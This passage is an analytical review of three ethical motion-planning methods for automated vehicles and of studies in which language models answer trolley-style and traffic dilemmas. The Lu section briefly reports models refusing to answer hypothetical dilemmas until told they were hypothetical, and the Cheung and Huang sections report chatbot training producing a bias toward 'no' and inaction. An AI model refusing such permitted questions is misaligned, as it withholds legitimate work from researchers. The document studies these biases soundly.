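Gros and colleagues don't let the weights decide everything. Their rule sorts actions into two harm groups, one for no injury or a minor injury and the other for a severe injury or a death. It then works as follows:

- If the actions are in different groups, the vehicle takes the one in the lower group.
- If both are in the lower group, it takes the one with the higher score under the non-critical weights.
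- If both are in the higher group, it takes the one with the higher score under the critical weights.

Gros and colleagues based the first part on a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm consistently dominated the other attributes. The main experiment could not test this, because no task paired a severe outcome with a minor one.

The rule treats similar increases in severity very differently. Nothing can compensate for the increase from a small fracture to a disability, since it crosses the boundary between groups. Disability and death are in the same group, so the victim's age or carelessness can outweigh the difference between them. Many people would probably want at least as much protection against the second increase as the first.

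Uncertainty makes the boundary harder to draw, because almost any path carries some chance of killing someone. The vehicle therefore needs a cut-off. Gros and colleagues suggest using thresholds for the probability and severity of harm but don't specify values. For example, a path could count as critical if the chance of a severe injury or death is at least 5%.

The path to the left has a 4.9% chance of killing the blameless 30-year-old, and the path to the right has a 5.1% chance of killing the careless 85-year-old. Only the right-hand path is critical, so the vehicle goes left. A moment later, a new sensor reading raises the risk on the left to 5.1%. Both paths are now critical, so the planner uses the weights, and the vehicle turns right because −2.24 is better than −5.90. A planner that recalculates throughout the manoeuvre could switch back and forth as its estimates fluctuate.

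The cut-off can also lead the vehicle to ignore a serious risk. Suppose staying in lane has a 4.9% chance of killing someone, and briefly entering a bus lane reduces this to 0.1%. Both paths are non-critical. If the vehicle scores the most likely outcome of each path, which is that nobody gets hurt, the paths differ only in legality. Staying in lane scores 0.02 and entering the bus lane, a minor infraction, scores −0.58, so the vehicle accepts the higher risk of killing someone to avoid using the bus lane.

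The survey data don't allow an obvious remedy, which is to multiply each outcome's score by its probability. The two sets of weights have separate scales, so they don't show how large a chance of death participants would accept to avoid a fracture that was certain to happen.

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that situations near the boundary can be hard to classify, and that misclassifying them could lead to inconsistent decisions. They also note that braking can turn a critical situation into a non-critical one, so both sets of weights may apply during the same event. New choice tasks that mix severe and minor outcomes and state their probabilities would help more than choosing the boundary carefully.

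### Ranking people instead of weighing attributes

Evans and colleagues' ethical valence theory ranks road users instead of giving weights to attributes. Each road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Each also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public would find it for the vehicle to protect that person. A "moral profile" specifies how the vehicle balances its passengers against everyone else.

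The theory applies only if every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger other road users or break a traffic rule. Otherwise the vehicle uses its ordinary planner.

Evans and colleagues' example ranking puts pedestrians under 18 first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. They based this order on studies including the Moral Machine, but did not take numerical weights from them. The Moral Machine hardly explains why pedestrians over 65 come second, since its players tended to spare younger people over older ones, but Evans and colleagues also considered physical vulnerability. German law would rule out using age to decide whose life to save.

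In the paper's worked example, a vehicle with three passengers must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Each action has an 80% chance of going as planned; otherwise, a neighbouring outcome occurs. The table shows the expected harm, based on the change in speed, and the choice under two profiles.

| | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the passengers if the vehicle aims for the car, the pedestrian or the wall | 7.02, 2.46, 12.64 | 4.08, 1.12, 4.86 |
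| Harm to the pedestrian in the same three cases | 1.57, 12.57, 1.57 | 0.56, 4.51, 0.56 |
| Choice under "risk-averse altruism" | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Choice under "threshold egoism" | Wall | Pedestrian |

Hitting the pedestrian would not harm the passengers, but the vehicle might miss and hit the car or the wall instead. At the higher speed, this gives 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46.

Under the altruistic profile, the vehicle protects the highest-ranked person unless the risk to its passengers is severe. Evans and colleagues rate the risk from every action at 54 km/h as severe, so the vehicle protects its passengers and hits the young pedestrian. Under the egoistic profile, the vehicle protects its passengers unless the risk to someone ranked above them is severe, so at the same speed it hits the wall.

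The "altruistic" vehicle therefore hits the pedestrian at the speed most likely to be fatal. A survey that asked people to choose between the two profiles by name would mostly measure how they feel about altruism and egoism. To learn which profile's decisions people prefer, researchers would have to show them the decisions in the table.

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues later combined the theory with several possible decision rules. They present the result as a way to evaluate whether people would accept a vehicle's decisions, and leave open which moral theory is correct.

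### Distributing risk among road users

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* takes up a question that both earlier methods partly leave open, namely whose risk a planner should reduce. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines risk in motion planning as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. Geisslinger and colleagues instead put everyone's risk into one formula:

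J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

The planner prefers paths with a low J_Risk. The terms stand for four principles:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M is based on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- J_R is a deduction for risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

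The fifth principle is the limit on acceptable risk in step 2. The formula leaves out age, gender and property damage. It also does not rank death against lifelong disability, because it measures harm only by how likely a serious injury is.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight as an example and did not take any of the weights from a survey. They said the next step was to ask users which values they prefer. They want the final values to reflect a consensus among all road users.

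The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" version that accounted only for the vehicle's own risk and a standard version that did not account for risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users could not react to the vehicle.

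Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical version produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, while the vehicle's own risk was similar. In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to other road users was similar under both versions, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulations therefore show that the weights can shift estimated risk, but do not reliably show that they prevent injuries.

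The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced the planner as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly. With equal weights, however, the formula can rank one path above another even though it is worse for one person and better for nobody. In the wheelchair story, suppose one path exposes the wheelchair user to a risk of 10 in a million and the other pedestrian to 2 in a million. A second path exposes both to 10 in a million, and the possible injuries are the same.

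| | Average risk | Difference in risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Second path | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The planner would choose the second path, unless speed or comfort changed the result. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Giving average risk more than twice the weight of equality would prevent this choice, for any number of road users.

The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. But their published formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and doesn't divide the deduction for responsibility. With two road users, a person who is 60% responsible has a net weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in these two terms, so putting that person in more danger would lower the value of the planner's cost function.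 This is presumably an oversight, and dividing the deduction as well would correct it.

TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the planner's public code, lets users switch between the ethical, selfish and standard settings by changing one word in a command. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads, so each scenario occupies one thread for roughly 14 minutes. That version is probably much too slow for a real vehicle.

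The three methods have complementary gaps:

| | Gros and colleagues | Evans and colleagues | Geisslinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When moral considerations apply | In every choice, with two sets of weights | Only in dilemmas | In all driving |
| Personal characteristics used | Age | Age, in the example | None |
| Source of the moral priorities | Choices by 87 participants | A ranking loosely based on surveys | Equal weights, as an example |
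| Test | Predicting survey answers | One dilemma at two speeds | 2,000 simulated scenarios |

When Gros and colleagues published their survey-based weights in December 2025, they had not yet tried them in a simulated vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues have a planner that drives in simulation, but it doesn't use weights from a survey.

### How a drawing could change the path

A hypothetical planner shows how a framing effect could change a vehicle's path. It chooses between path X, which has a physical harm of 0.5 and no vehicle damage, and path Y, which has a vehicle damage of 0.5 and no physical harm. Both scales run from 0 to 1. The planner's weights are the average relevance scores for the non-critical scenario about preserving the car, from either the drawings or the animations.

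| Source of the weights | Cost of path X | Cost of path Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 2.66 × 0.5 = 1.33 | 3.81 × 0.5 = 1.91 | X |
| Animations | 3.38 × 0.5 = 1.69 | 3.11 × 0.5 = 1.56 | Y |

If relevance scores were used as weights, the scores from the drawings would make the vehicle hurt someone to avoid damage to itself, while the scores from the animations would make it accept the damage. This is only an illustration, because Gros and colleagues don't use relevance scores as weights.

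The medium affects the choice only in some cases. If the physical harm on path X stays at 0.5, the two sets of weights lead to different choices only when the damage on path Y is between about 0.35 and 0.54. With either set, the vehicle takes path Y below that range and path X above it. Researchers could report such ranges for any weight that changes with the presentation, so that engineers would know which decisions to distrust.

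The two-stage rule would not prevent the reversal, because no injury and a minor injury are in the same group. A legal rule that puts people before property would prevent it by requiring path Y in both cases. But the law can't settle a similar reversal between two attributes it allows a vehicle to consider, such as a pedestrian's vulnerability and the legality of the manoeuvre.

### Updating the weights

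Gros and colleagues don't intend the first set of weights to be final. They propose a socio-technological feedback (SOTEF) loop, which consists of four connected loops:

- Governance checks the rules against the law and society's moral limits.
- Design turns people's preferences into rules for the vehicle.
- Development builds and tests a system that follows those rules.
- Operation adapts the system to local conditions and reports problems to the other three.

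The researchers next plan to show people simulations of the vehicle's decisions, along with the attributes it prioritised and why. If participants keep rejecting decisions about responsibility, for example, the researchers could let the weight of responsibility depend on the person's age, or add an attribute. Researchers in other countries could repeat the survey and estimate weights for those countries.

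The simulations would show participants the consequences of their answers, but they can also introduce new framing effects. Gros and colleagues estimated the weights from responses to text, so if people reject a decision after watching an animation, the change in medium may be the reason. Updating the weights would then replace the text results with the animation results, even though nobody had changed their mind. Explaining a decision could also persuade people to accept it when they would otherwise have rejected it.

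Researchers could separate these causes by showing some participants the original text and others the simulation, with and without the explanation. They should also decide in advance how much disagreement would justify changing the weights. Otherwise they could keep adjusting them until one group of participants approved.

The method of consultation matters too. Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people and held workshops to find out how the public could help shape an ethical goal function for an urban bus service. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicle must always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents who had to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury wanted it to minimise harm. The workshop participants may have been thinking about driving in general, so a designer shouldn't assume they wanted the vehicle to obey the rules even when that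 would injure someone.

### What vehicles on the road do

The evidence for all three methods comes from surveys, calculations and simulations. It doesn't show whether any commercial operator uses moral weights obtained from the public. Reed Mobility wrote in 2023 that only one or two genuinely driverless services had appeared on public roads in the early 2020s, and that the public had little say in the technology. Gros and colleagues describe their model as a first step, not a complete ethical system for a vehicle.

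Operators also have reasons to avoid an explicit table of weights. Evans (2025) noted in slides for a talk that public bodies do not permit decisions that trade people off against one another or use characteristics such as gender. A table that gives a 30-year-old a different weight from an 85-year-old would be hard to defend under such rules, whatever survey the weights came from.

A planner trades risk against other goals even if nobody has written down a moral weight. Suppose a vehicle waits 20 seconds behind a cyclist because overtaking would add a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury. That choice amounts to accepting 20 million seconds of delay, or about 230 days, for each severe injury avoided. Overtaking would imply that avoiding the injury is not worth that much delay. A regulator could calculate such exchange rates from recordings of the vehicle's driving and the operator's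 risk estimates, then ask the public whether they are acceptable.

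## Language models that answer the same dilemmas

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer any dilemma that researchers put into words. A model could make decisions in a vehicle. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) describes experimental systems in which a model receives camera images and other sensor data and produces control signals. Models could also answer questionnaires in place of people, which would be much cheaper.

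A language model whose answers resemble the human average isn't necessarily fit to guide a vehicle's decisions or to stand in for survey participants. Moral Machine players favoured the young, which German law forbids a vehicle to do when lives are unavoidably at risk. A stand-in for survey participants has to reproduce people's disagreements and the way their answers change with the question, and matching the average doesn't show that a model can do this.

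### How close models come to the human average

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas. Models that reason at length before answering judged only 5,000 because they are slower. Takemoto calculated each model's AMCE for the nine factors and measured how far these effects were from those of human players:

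D = √(Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ)²)

Here mₖ is the model's effect for factor k, and hₖ is the human effect.

Larger models' answers tended to be closer to people's. The distance D fell roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A tenfold increase in size reduces D by about 21%, and halving D requires a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models' answers closer to people's, especially for small models. Release date made no difference after Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models were released in 2024 or 2025, so the data could hardly show a trend over time.

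A coin toss provides a baseline for these distances. All nine of its effects are zero, and its distance from the human players is 1.0 to 1.1. If Takemoto's simplest regression measures size in billions of parameters, it predicts a distance of about 1.39 for a typical model with one billion parameters and about 0.71 for one with a trillion. The small model would be further from people than the coin toss, which can happen if it has strong preferences that people don't share.

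A shorter distance isn't always an improvement either. A model that ignored age and sex, as German law requires in these dilemmas, but matched the average player on everything else would have a distance of √(0.49² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.50. It could only get closer to the average player by taking age or sex into account, which would break that rule. Takemoto acknowledges that the players were mostly Western and that their average is not a universal moral standard.

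### Models that nearly always save the pedestrians

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a vehicle's brakes fail. In "Case 1" it swerves into a barrier and endangers its passengers, and in "Case 2" it continues and hits pedestrians. The researchers varied the size of each group, its shares of young people and women, its risk of death and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios. They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and four models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large.

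GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did so almost every time. A logit model needs choices that vary, so Xu and colleagues could estimate useful weights only for GPT-4. GPT-4 was more likely to save the passengers when there were more of them, when more of them were young or female, and when they faced a higher risk.

The researchers say that the models tend to minimise overall harm, but GPT-4's published weights don't fit that claim well. Suppose six passengers would each face a 60% risk of death and two pedestrians a 40% risk, and that half of each group is young and half is female. Swerving would cause 3.6 expected deaths and continuing would cause 0.8. The weights predict that GPT-4 would save the passengers in only 15% of cases if the variable for pedestrian behaviour is 0, and in 71% if it is 1. The paper is inconsistent about which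 value means jaywalking, but it is presumably 1, because the researchers report that GPT-4 blames jaywalkers. If so, GPT-4 would usually swerve to protect two pedestrians who are crossing legally, at the expense of 2.8 extra expected deaths.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from a preference for pedestrians. Saving them always meant swerving and was always Case 1, so a model that favoured the first option would give the same answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Takemoto used the same prompt for every model and expects, but doesn't show, that other prompts would produce the same trend.

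### A model trained to be selfish

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give a model a particular set of preferences. They trained two versions of GPT-4o (August 2024) on 400 examples each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to maximise

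½ × (payoff given what the other player is likely to do) + ½ × (payoff if the other player does the same)

The researchers then put questions from two of the American studies to both versions and to the original GPT-4o. Both studies had found a gap between approving of a vehicle and buying it. The researchers ran each study 200 times per model. The models often refused to answer at first, so the researchers added an instruction describing the scenarios as hypothetical.

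All three models answered every time that killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians was the moral choice, while 74% to 79% of people gave that answer. The second set of questions involved 20 pedestrians and a vehicle carrying the respondent and one other person. The table shows the average likelihood of buying each type of vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Vehicle and other passenger | Original GPT-4o | "Rational" | "Moral" | People |
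|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 | 27 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 36.5 |
| Protects its passengers, family member | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 46.4 |
| Protects its passengers, coworker | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41.3 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the rational version's drop from 87.5 to 20 as self-interest. But a selfish buyer should want the vehicle that protects its passengers, and this model's likelihood of buying one was 0. The average of 20 is also misleading, because its standard deviation of 40.1 is what would result if the model had answered 0 in 160 runs and 100 in the other 40. In most runs with a family member, it apparently put its likelihood of buying either vehicle at 0. The moral version gave about the same likelihood of buying the vehicle that saves the most lives as the original GPT-4o did. The training clearly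 changed some answers, but there is little sign that the selfishness learned in the game carried over to answers about vehicles.

### Saying no and doing nothing

Someone who answers yes to "Should the vehicle swerve?" should answer no to "Should the vehicle stay in its lane?" *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested this kind of consistency in people and in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas involved topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, not traffic.

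*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, language models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Both biases persisted in the second study, which used rewritten versions of the dilemmas and 474 new participants.

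The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, such as whether to leave an important call to help a roommate. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the yes and no wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

In the last study, the version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore probably causes the biases, at least in Llama.

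GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o showed omission bias in other dilemmas, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment they almost always swerved rather than keeping the vehicle on course. A preference for inaction in other dilemmas is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do at a crosswalk.

### What a yes or no answer mixes together

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed up this work with ten newer models and 1.35 million trials. The 20 dilemmas again did not involve traffic, but the method is easy to explain with the crosswalk. Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports swerving when "yes" means swerve, and p₋ the probability when "no" means swerve. Then

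z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, estimates the model's view on swerving, and the second, b, is the effect of the question's form. If a model supports swerving 20% of the time under one form and 80% under the other, z is 0 and b is −0.6. The model has no clear view on swerving but a strong tendency to say no.

Huang also reversed the order of the options, which separates a preference for a word from a preference for its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, b was −0.91, close to the limit of −1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. Extended reasoning moved b 0.70 closer to zero.

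GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on this test (−0.08). But when the options were labelled A and B instead of yes and no, it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed (0.42). A bias toward the word "no" had presumably offset this tendency.

These biases matter most in close calls. Huang models the two probabilities with a logit formula:

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

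Here θ is the model's view, measured by separate ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the question form's effect, and s is how gradually the model's answer changes with θ. With m and s both at 0.2, a model with no view (θ = 0) supports swerving 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. With θ = 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. A test of only easy dilemmas, where θ is far from 0, could therefore make a biased model look consistent.

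Every configuration had at least one statistically significant bias. This is weak evidence of bias in the least biased configurations, such as Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, because Huang estimated about a dozen effects for each configuration without correcting for the number of tests. If those estimates were independent, a model with no bias would still produce at least one significant result almost half the time (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). The largest biases are far too big to be chance results.

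Letting models state their decision in their own words avoided most of the problem. They made a clear choice in 97.5% of answers, and two other models that classified these answers agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also matched the models' separate ratings fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

### Other changes to the prompt

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect on models' judgments, but changing the point of view or asking for the explanation before the verdict changed whom the models blamed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding emotional but irrelevant text could shift models' judgments by more than 30%.

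*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini 1,000 times each whether "I" should pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes in 41.5% of answers and o1-mini in 99.2%. The repetitions make these percentages precise for that wording, but they don't show whether the difference would hold with another wording. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a better design, asking three equivalent questions in two option orders, ten times each, for 60 answers per scenario.

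There is less evidence on the effect of prompt language. Xu and colleagues worked in Korea but used English prompts, and note that other languages might give different results. They cite a 2024 study of trolley problems in which models' moral reasoning varied with the language of the prompt. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares English, Hebrew and Russian, but it deals with cognitive biases in general.

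### Models in place of participants

Lu and colleagues review evidence for and against using models as participants. GPT-3 reproduced several well-known results from economics experiments. One suggested use is to try out an experiment cheaply before running it with people. But other researchers found that changing one feature of a scenario can also change how a model fills in features that should stay the same. In a vehicle survey, a model given a scenario in which a pedestrian crossed on red might also answer as if he were drunk, and the estimated weight of legality would then include the weight of drunkenness.

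Repeated answers from one model also vary much less than answers from different people, so running GPT-4o 200 times is closer to interviewing one person 200 times than to surveying 200 people. When Lu and colleagues asked how strongly a vehicle should prioritize saving lives over protecting its passengers, people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 on a 100-point scale, while the models' standard deviations ranged from 0 to 12.

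A model could still help researchers find ambiguous questions before a survey. It would be a poor guide to how much wording affects people, since the effect was two to seven times as large in the four models Cheung and colleagues tested as in people. Whether models are generally more sensitive to wording than people is still an open question, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). Even a model that reproduced people's answers exactly would not give pedestrians a say in the rules that put them at risk.

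### Which models researchers have tested

| Study | Models | Released | Traffic dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral-Large | 2023–2024 | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o and two fine-tuned versions | 2024 | Yes |
| Takemoto | 75 configurations from several families | 95% in 2024–2025 | Yes |
| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 | 2023–2024 | No |
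| Huang | Five Claude models (4.5 to 5), three GPT models (5.4 to 5.6), two Gemini models (3 and 3.1) | 2025–2026 | No |

*A moral Turing test* was published in August 2026 but tested only models from the GPT-3.5 era. It reports that these models, like people, are more reluctant to cause harm when they must do so in person, as in the footbridge dilemma.

Researchers have tested newer models for framing effects, but the three vehicle studies all predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In Huang's data, neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it had, so GPT-4o's answers to the crosswalk dilemmas are weak evidence of how its successors would answer.
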